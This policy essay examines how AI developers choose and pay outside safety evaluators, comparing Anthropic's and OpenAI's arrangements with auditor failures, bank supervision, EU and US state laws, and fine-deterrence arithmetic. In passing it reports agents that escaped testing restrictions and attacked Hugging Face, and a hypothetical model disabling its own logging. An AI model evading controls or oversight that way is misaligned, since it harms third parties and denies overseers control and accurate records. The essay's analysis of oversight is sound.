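Critics mostly compare the OpenAI agreements with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

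An outsider could learn from staff messages how OpenAI came to restart its cyber tests shortly before the July attack. Messages written at the time can show who was worried and who overruled them, whereas official incident records may describe such a decision after the fact.

The terms also differ for each group. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI in many cases approves individual members of the research teams, and can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright; OpenAI contests the suit.) OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment was narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had also wanted to study internal incidents.

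thezvi raises a more serious problem, which is that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. All of them concern models, tests and monitoring. Someone could complete every one of these assessments competently without learning whether managers ignore warnings.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also objected. All three had been closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI said it dismissed them for inappropriately sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he had watched auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak, who was the technical contact for the two outside evaluators, called the pledge "an awkward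 overpromise" and said OpenAI wanted to abandon it quietly.

The three dismissed employees have a grievance against OpenAI, and it isn't publicly clear whether the dismissals were justified. They also know more than most critics about how the company deals with evaluators. Even if the dismissals were justified, an employee thinking of telling Apollo something awkward will probably remember them.

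OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and can request official statements about things they have heard informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Transluce and OpenAI plan to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

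The point about standards is partly fair. Anthropic has also said that the rules for access, reporting and funding are unsettled, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. But we don't need an industry standard to tell whether an evaluator has the same access as an employee. OpenAI's own description in November was more modest than Altman's. The company promised "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

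Apollo accepted less than it had asked for. Seven weeks before the agreement, it argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. The next day, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers gave their findings little weight. Apollo may well have decided that four months of partial access was better than none. OpenAI could offer such terms because it could choose another evaluator, or none, while Apollo had no other way to see OpenAI's training data.

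### Comparing both schemes with the evaluators' conditions

Evaluators had published a list of minimum terms before either company announced its agreements. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, released *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) on September 18 with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It had more than 200 by October. Several signatories work for evaluators that would gain from better access, so the letter is partly a negotiating position.

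The letter's condition on access is the easiest to check. Under it, embedded evaluators should see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties, and should be able to talk to staff one to one. METR's access at Anthropic comes close to this, but it excludes model architecture and legally privileged material, which the letter's exceptions don't cover. Evaluators may rarely need either. OpenAI's agreements fall well short of the letter's condition.

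The signatories' condition on publication is that evaluators should release their findings and evidence after time-limited redaction. They accept redactions that protect critical intellectual property, security, privacy or public safety. Anthropic could therefore argue that its large redactions in November met the condition, since it said they protected information useful to competitors. This is a weakness in the letter, because a company can describe most of what an evaluator learns about training as intellectual property, and the signatories name nobody to settle disputes over what is critical. SecureBio's need for approval and the ban on Transluce discussing internal-only models clearly break the condition. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the forum, is also Transluce's head of governance, so even an organisation that helped to promote the conditions has accepted terms that fall short of them.

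The signatories also ask for several evaluators with different expertise, and OpenAI does better on this than Anthropic. OpenAI's four assessors use different methods and examine different parts of the problem, so they are less likely to all miss the same things. Anthropic relies on METR alone for its deepest review, although it is working with SecureBio and Accenture and talking to others, including Hugging Face.

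Evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer, according to the letter. METR seems to meet this condition, but Accenture, which Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator, does not. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the evaluation. Its chief executive, Marc Warner, has said that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports, but Accenture would have more to lose than a nonprofit from a quarrel with Anthropic.

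Goodfire looks more like a contractor to OpenAI than an auditor, because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its work. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to stay independent, but people who might one day sell a company to OpenAI have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

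The protections against retaliation and the right to speak directly to a company's board are harder to assess. The letter calls for limits on retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. Neither company has announced comparable protections, and an evaluator may not learn how well protected it is until it has published something damaging.

No comparable agreement at Google, Meta or xAI seems to be public, and nobody has announced a team of evaluators working inside any of the three. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI both endorsed the idea of embedded evaluators in September, and all three companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge that includes independent review. Google and Meta also took part in METR's four-company study early in the year, but that study lasted only a month.

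### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators. Researchers have too few AI audits to measure how this affects findings, but an experiment on factory pollution in Gujarat, India, tested this. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

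Gujarat already required many polluting plants to have a private audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who sent the readings to the state's pollution regulator. Researchers working with the regulator randomly placed about half of 473 plants in a reformed system for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Independent technicians then visited some plants without warning and repeated the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings had been.

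Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the researchers' own checks found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the reformed system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once. They reported more truthfully at plants in the reformed system but still gave false readings at the others, so the improvement came from the terms of the job rather than from hiring more honest people. Plants in the reformed system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

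The researchers introduced the main changes together, so the experiment can't show whether random assignment, central payment or re-checks mattered most. The re-checks probably had a strong effect, since even a modest rate makes repeated lying risky. If technicians repeat one reading in five at random, an auditor who falsifies 10 readings has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none of them will be re-checked.

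In an AI version, every frontier developer might pay a fee into a fund run by someone else. The fund would draw an evaluator by lot from an approved list, pay it, and hire a second team to repeat a random sample of its tests. Neither Anthropic's scheme nor OpenAI's has any of these features. The lottery would need some care, because there are few qualified evaluators and they have different skills. Drawing a biosecurity group to review a company's cyber safeguards, for example, would be pointless.

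Re-checks would also be less decisive for AI than for chimneys. The particulate limit in Gujarat was a fixed number, and a second technician could measure the same chimney a few days later. There is no similar standard for checking an evaluator's judgement that a model is "probably safe". Two honest teams might disagree about it, so it would be hard to prove from a disagreement that an evaluator had been dishonest.

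There is no sign that AI evaluators invent results as the Gujarat auditors did. The pressure on them is more likely to affect which questions they ask and how bluntly they write. METR has acknowledged that the risk of discouraging other developers influenced its report on the July attack. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

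### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen's work for Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, is the most famous failure of an auditor chosen and paid by its client. Andersen had the kind of access an AI evaluator would want. Its staff worked full time in Enron's headquarters and could follow the company's business from day to day, but they still approved accounts that hid large debts and overstated profits.

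In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, mainly consulting. A harsh audit could have cost Andersen both. In February 2001 senior partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew the accounting was risky, also noted that the fees might one day reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep the client. Soon afterwards Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting expert who had objected to some of Enron's methods, lost his role in overseeing the account after complaints from Enron.

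Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It set up a public board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies, and barred those firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Independent directors, rather than managers, now hire the auditor and set its pay. The lead partner on an audit must step aside after five years. If a company hires a member of the audit team into a top financial job, the audit firm can't audit that company for a year.

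Under the Act, listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, though through directors who are supposed to be independent of management. In 2023 the new board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. They pick riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, but the finding suggests that someone needs to keep checking the auditors.

Rules like these would call Accenture's independence from Anthropic into question, because Accenture is both an evaluator and a business partner. The rule on hiring would also matter, because AI evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group of people, and an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to soften criticism of it. It is useful for people to move from developers to evaluators, since former employees know where to look for problems. Beth Barnes, who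 founded METR, had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind.

### Are they like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares its arrangement with American regulators' practice of stationing inspectors inside the largest banks. The work is similar in some ways. Bank inspectors read internal documents, question staff and follow a bank's decisions over months or years, so they can notice problems that a short visit would miss.

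Bank examiners have much more authority than METR. Federal law lets them inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The regulator can order the bank to stop a dangerous practice, fine it, or remove its executives. A bank can't end the examination because it dislikes the results, or exclude part of its business from it. METR works inside Anthropic by invitation and has only the powers Anthropic agreed to give it.

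The number of evaluators also matters. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, whose staff rotate, and that six people with an employee's access also face an employee's volume of documents. Krell would still rather have the six than none. AI tools can do some of the reading, but METR found its AI analysts unreliable when it used them at OpenAI.

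METR has a clear advantage over a bank examiner because it can publish its findings. Bank examination reports are confidential, partly because bad news could start a bank run, so the public often learns about a serious warning only after the bank has failed.

Bank supervision also shows that examiners can stay independent while charging the industry they examine. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gets most of its budget from charges on those banks, and a bank can't withhold payment after a critical examination. Fees become a problem when a bank can choose its examiner. In 2007 Countrywide, then a leading American mortgage lender, changed its legal form and moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and also depended on fees from the institutions it supervised. Countrywide was in deep trouble within a year, and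 in 2010 Congress voted to abolish the office.

Legal powers don't guarantee effective oversight either. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. Examiners had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but had been slow to make it fix them.

### The evaluators' own money

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment from developers for its assessments. It relies on donations, and had about $71 million in commitments by August 2026. It accepts free use of developers' models, but the $400,000 worth it used at OpenAI is less than 1% of its commitments, so METR could probably afford to pay for it. METR depends more on developers' permission to use unreleased models, which it can't secure with donations.

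Donors may have biases of their own. METR's donors tend to be worried about catastrophic risks from AI, and a sceptic might suspect METR of finding what they fear. The November report gives some evidence against this. According to thezvi, METR's team was surprised to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic. METR's May review of Anthropic's claims about automated research had reached a reassuring conclusion.

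Donations might not cover auditing for the whole industry. If thorough, continuous auditing cost $5 million a year for each developer, consistent with Brundage and colleagues' rough estimates, $71 million would cover six developers for a little over two years, with nothing left for METR's research. Hiring is currently a tighter limit than money. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised. Developers compete for the same people and can offer them shares in companies that may soon be worth more than a trillion dollars.

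Commercial evaluators can grow faster because their clients pay them. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, about 14 times METR's total commitments. OpenAI says it offers outside testers payment or free use of its models, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. This meets one of the conditions in the evaluators' letter, but testers still have an incentive to please the company because they may worry about being hired again.

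Anthropic is also discussing pilot projects in which nonprofits would use their own money. The evaluators would then take no money from the developer, but charitable donors would be paying for a service that the developer could easily afford, and only nonprofits with wealthy supporters could take part. A compulsory levy on developers, paid into a central fund, would avoid both problems if the developers had no say in how the fund spent it.

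## What can the law force a frontier developer to accept?

METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to let it in. A legal duty would remove that choice, but few laws impose one. The European Union's AI Act lets officials test a model themselves and order it off the market. American state laws mostly make developers publish documents and report serious incidents, although Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit from 2028.

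| Rule | Who inspects | Who chooses the inspector | What the developer must show | After a bad finding | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission or its experts | The Commission | Documents, the model and, if needed, source code | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw the model; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | August 2, 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | A private auditor, every year | The developer | Whatever the auditor reasonably needs | A published report; possible fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | January 1, 2028 |
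| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Private auditors that the state has approved or registered | The developer, if it wants an audit | Whatever the two sides agree | Nothing automatic | SB 813 criteria due by January 1, 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | No outside inspector; a state office receives reports | Nobody | A safety framework and incident reports | Possible fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | January 1, 2027 |
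| White House Accord | An outside auditor or evaluator | The developer | Its safety controls | A committee of the company's board oversees the response | Signed September 29, 2026; voluntary |

### The European Commission's powers

The AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk". These developers must test their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 and Grok 4 are well above that threshold and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is just below it. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

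Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can first demand documents and information, and fine a developer that gives incomplete or misleading answers. If it still can't tell whether the developer is complying, the Commission or independent experts it appoints can evaluate the model, through the ordinary interface or with deeper access that includes source code. A panel of independent scientists can also prompt an evaluation by warning the Commission about a systemic risk.

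If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. Where necessary, it can also tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may instead accept the developer's offer to fix the problem and make that commitment binding.

A developer that refuses access or ignores an order faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, 500 times Illinois's maximum fine for a repeat violation. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. Whether a fine of that size would deter a dominant developer depends on what it would gain by ignoring the order.

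The Commission sent its first binding requests for information in August 2026. Requesting information is the mildest of its powers, but the requests have a legal force that METR's lack, because a developer that misleads METR breaks a contract at most.

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The Commission might therefore have had no clear right to inspect the internal research model behind the July attack on Hugging Face. Models on sale before August 2, 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

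A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to meet their duties under the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they find no suitable evaluator after a proper search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days. After release, they must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who publish findings responsibly.

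These terms address several of the complaints about OpenAI's recent agreements, but the developer still chooses the evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these terms, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that doesn't sign must find another way to show the Commission that it complies.

### Illinois requires an audit

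Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, a frontier AI law, on July 6, 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as modelled largely on laws in California and New York. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), its main addition is independent verification, since the earlier laws rely on developers' self-reporting.

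Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the audit of companies that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. That computing threshold is ten times the EU's. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 is above the Illinois threshold and GPT-5 is below it, though OpenAI's newer models may well exceed it.

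From January 1, 2028, such a company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised crimes by the model, or loss of control. The framework must cover internal use as well as public release. The company must then hire an outsider every year to check whether it has complied with the law.

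The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. The company may make the auditor read them on its premises and may forbid notes and copies. It may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a joint business group like the one Accenture runs with Anthropic would disqualify an auditor.

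The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the rules, assess the company's internal controls, and explain the methods used. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also gets the redacted copy. Its officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may still withhold trade secrets and information about security or public safety.

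The Act does not let the state halt a model after a bad audit. The attorney general can sue a company that skips the audit, makes false statements about catastrophic risk, or fails to follow its own framework. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can bring such a case, because the Act gives private citizens no right to sue.

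From 2027 an Illinois Act bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement lists owners, addresses and contacts, and the Act gives no safety grounds for rejecting it, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

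In the hypothetical case of the model that turned off its logging, an Illinois auditor would have a strong claim to see the logs. If the company had made misleading public claims about the test, the attorney general could sue. But audits are annual and the release was three weeks away, so the model would probably have been on sale for months before anyone read the report. At the recent pace, the lead among AI companies would change about seven times between audits.

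The company also writes the framework that it must follow. Suppose one company promises to stop a test as soon as an agent escapes its restrictions, and another promises only to review the escape within a month. If both restart their tests the next day, only the first has broken its framework. The law requires the framework to cover ten topics, so a company cannot ignore internal use or theft, but the company decides how strict to be.

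The incident-reporting rules are narrower than they sound. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. The July attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and caused no known damage on the scale of $1 billion, so it would probably have counted only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. A company could dispute each part of that definition.

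Whistleblower protection begins sooner, in 2027. From then on, a developer can't punish employees who work on critical safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the state, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Outside auditors aren't on that list, so an employee who privately warned Apollo or METR might have to rely on other laws for protection.

### Approved auditors that nobody has to hire

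California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about AI auditors on September 9, 2026. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 creates a more selective status, the "independent verification organization", for auditors that have shown they can assess the risks of an AI system.

According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish criteria for this status by January 1, 2028. The agency must consider an auditor's expertise, conflicts of interest and freedom from the assessed company's control. It must also develop procedures for suspending auditors for problems such as misleading reports and poor cybersecurity. Auditors may charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

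The law expressly does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations before it builds, releases or runs a model. An early version would have encouraged certification by giving certified developers a defence against some injury claims. Under the final law, an audit done to a recognised standard is only relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, and doesn't decide the case.

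SB 813 could still matter outside California. If an insurer, a large customer or another state wanted developers to use a competent auditor, it could require one that California has approved. Illinois auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and California's criteria might become part of those standards. But both states' laws set the date of January 1, 2028, so Illinois auditors may have to start before anyone has used California's criteria.

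California's existing law on frontier developers, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't require an outside audit. New York's amended RAISE Act is similar. It sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law has no such ban, so New York officials, like those in Illinois, can demand information and seek fines but can't keep a model off the market on safety grounds.

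### Could Washington override the states?

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws now amount to a national standard in practice, because developers are unlikely to build a different model for each state. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call them part of an emerging patchwork. Both descriptions are partly right, since all three laws impose similar duties to publish and report, but only Illinois requires an audit.

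Opponents of state AI laws have tried to block them through the federal government. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

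Pritzker presents the Illinois law as a response to federal inaction. The Daily Herald quotes him saying that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation". Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that by mid-November 2026 some members of Congress had proposed a bill to require independent security audits of the most powerful models, but Congress was still debating what to do.

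Illinois officials can approve federal rules for developers to follow instead of the state's, but only if those rules include independent audits that are at least roughly as strict. Congress isn't bound by that condition. If it passed weaker rules that expressly replaced state law, the Illinois audit requirement could end before the first audit took place.

### A pledge without a definition

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest thing to a national audit commitment. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on September 29, 2026. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, it calls on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check whether the controls work. The accord also asks for internal teams to deal with problems and for an independent board committee to oversee the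 findings and the response.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but a company that ignores it faces no fine under the accord, and no official can order an assessment.

Desai mainly criticizes the accord for not defining who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to assess them. It could also agree to a narrow assessment that customers might mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships, and outside review of assessors' work. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from such rules, but the gap she describes is real.

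The dispute is partly between two professions. Assurance firms have experience with evidence, internal controls and conflicts of interest, while technical evaluators know how models behave and how attackers might misuse them. Desai thinks neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess everything. In their September letter, the evaluators ask for stricter independence than accreditation alone would provide, because they want to rule out other significant business with the developer. Under the accord, a company can choose whichever test suits it.

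According to ITPro, OpenAI said that its November agreements with outside evaluators support its commitments under the accord. As Desai describes it, the accord would not stop OpenAI from counting even Goodfire's work toward those commitments, although that work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

### When a broken promise is illegal

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences if customers rely on it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can act against companies that deceive the public. If a developer falsely told customers that outsiders had checked its controls, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive even though no law required the check.

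An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The FTC can demand documents and testimony and ask a court to enforce its demands. It generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can negotiate an order that lasts for years and seek penalties if the company breaks it.

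Such an order can require outside assessments, and Facebook's history shows why the terms matter. A 2012 order made Facebook hire an assessor to review its privacy practices every two years for 20 years. In 2017 the assessor, the accounting firm PwC, found that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively, although Facebook had known since 2015 that an app developer had passed users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the order, and the settlement gave the FTC the right to approve and remove the assessor.

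The FTC has also made companies delete AI models. A 2021 settlement required the photo app Everalbum to destroy facial recognition models it had developed with users' pictures without proper consent. The FTC can force such a deletion only after an investigation, and only if the company agrees or the FTC wins its case.

### California's case against OpenAI

California has moved faster. The state opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on November 16. Reuters describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks.

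The state makes two claims under general laws that long predate frontier AI. It says OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safeguards and letting agents enter other people's systems. It also calls OpenAI's unsafe testing a public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community. Neither claim requires a death or $1 billion in damage, so they cover incidents that the newer AI laws might miss.

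The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number still matters because a state with a subpoena learned about similar incidents, which METR's investigators had agreed not to study.

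The state did not get everything it wanted from the subpoena. The complaint says that OpenAI answered with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, disputed the general picture, telling the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general, published detailed technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. He also argued that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If the case continues, the state's lawyers can seek internal messages and question staff under oath, which none of OpenAI's outside evaluators can do.

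A trial might also settle conflicting accounts of how OpenAI learned it had lost control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it found out only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI's technical report instead credits the company's own alert of July 19. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

The state wants a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be only $400,000. But courts can count violations in other ways, such as by how many misleading statements reached the public. In 2020 a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay about $344 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. An appeals court later reduced this to $302 million.

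The order a judge could issue matters more than the penalties. The state wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and to make its testing safe. A judge could therefore require OpenAI to contain its agents better, for instance, or forbid a kind of test until it does. No American regulator could impose such a condition under the state AI laws described above. But the case could take years. California's best-known public nuisance case, against makers of lead paint, began in 2000 and ended in a settlement in 2019.

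### Small firms, captured auditors and missing standards

Critics of compulsory audits often worry about cost. Desai favours outside assessment but warns that smaller firms may be unable to afford an expensive process. The Illinois audit requirement avoids most of this problem because it applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate, a basic audit would cost at most 0.12% of that revenue. Smaller companies could still end up paying for audits if large customers came to expect them from everyone. The EU's duties don't depend on revenue in the same way, so a young company that trained a very large model would have to meet them.

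The charge that the industry will capture its auditors is harder to answer. In both Illinois and California, the company under review can choose and pay the auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. California must also include engineers from competing AI companies in the working groups that help write its criteria. These engineers know the technology but have an interest in easy tests. The law requires safety experts in the same groups, and the state can withdraw an auditor's approval, though it need not repeat any of the auditor's tests.

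Illinois already requires large developers to share the cost of administering its law, in proportion to their size or another measure the state works out. It could have gone further by using a similar levy to pay auditors and assigning them itself. The European Commission already avoids the problem when it appoints its own experts, although it has to find qualified people who don't depend on the same few companies for work.

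Auditors also lack agreed standards, and a legal duty to audit doesn't create them. Illinois requires "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but two auditors could examine the same company and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking the law. Supporters of the law can reply that standards develop through use and that the duty gives people a reason to write them. The Act helps a little by making auditors disclose their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed, so outsiders can compare audits.

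## What would make a dominant developer change course?

A developer will act on an unwelcome finding if ignoring it would cost more. For a rule backed by fines, this gives a simple deterrence condition. Let F be the fine, p the chance that the developer has to pay it, and g what the developer gains by breaking the rule. The fine deters only if

p × F > g

A developer with yearly sales of $70 billion, for example, would face a maximum EU fine of $2.1 billion, or 3% of turnover. If the developer expects a 20% chance of having to pay it, the expected cost is $420 million. A month without sales would cost about $5.8 billion, nearly 14 times as much. Even if the fine were certain, it would equal only about 11 days of sales. An official who can stop a company from selling therefore usually has much more leverage than one who can only fine it.

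Fines can still enforce duties that are cheap to meet. The next table shows the lowest chance of punishment that would deter the same company, calculated as the saving from breaking a rule divided by the maximum fine. The audit costs are within Brundage and colleagues' estimates.

| What the developer avoids | Saving | Maximum fine | Chance of a fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough outside testing, under EU rules | $5 million | $2.1 billion | 0.24% |
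| A basic audit, under Illinois law | $600,000 | $1 million | 60% |
| A month without sales, under EU rules | $5.8 billion | $2.1 billion | No chance is high enough |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to India's data protection law, but counts reputational damage as well as the fine. If compliance costs 100 million rupees, the maximum penalty is 2.5 billion and the reputational loss is 1 billion, a 2.9% chance of punishment is enough to make compliance worthwhile. These amounts are illustrative too, but they suggest that the regulator's ability to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine.

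Deterrence also depends on whether the company keeps what it gained. In *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), which deals with lying in supply chains, the fine has to exceed g/p if the company keeps the gain after being caught, and g(1 − p)/p if it loses the gain, where g is the gain and p is the chance of detection. For a gain of $5.8 billion and a 20% chance of detection, these come to about $29 billion and $23 billion. At a 50% chance, they fall to about $12 billion and $6 billion. California's demand that OpenAI give up its profits from the alleged misconduct would therefore deter others only slightly unless they also expected to be caught.

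If lawmakers set enormous fines, auditors' mistakes would do a lot of harm to innocent companies. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models this problem for people who game automated decisions. In the model, a firm that ignores the harm to the wrongly accused prefers the harshest penalty and the least detection, because detection costs money. If that harm counts, and grows with the square of the penalty, the best penalty does not depend on how tempting cheating is, so a greater temptation calls for more detection rather than a harsher penalty.

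### What the sum leaves out

Holding back one model would cost the company less than the $5.8 billion, because its older models would stay on sale, some customers would wait, and not all lost sales are lost profit. If the new model would bring in a fifth of sales, a month's delay would cost about $1.2 billion. If the delay is certain, that is still more than the expected fine. A power to stop sales is strongest when it applies automatically, because if officials would impose the delay in only one case in five, its expected cost would fall to about $233 million, less than the expected fine.

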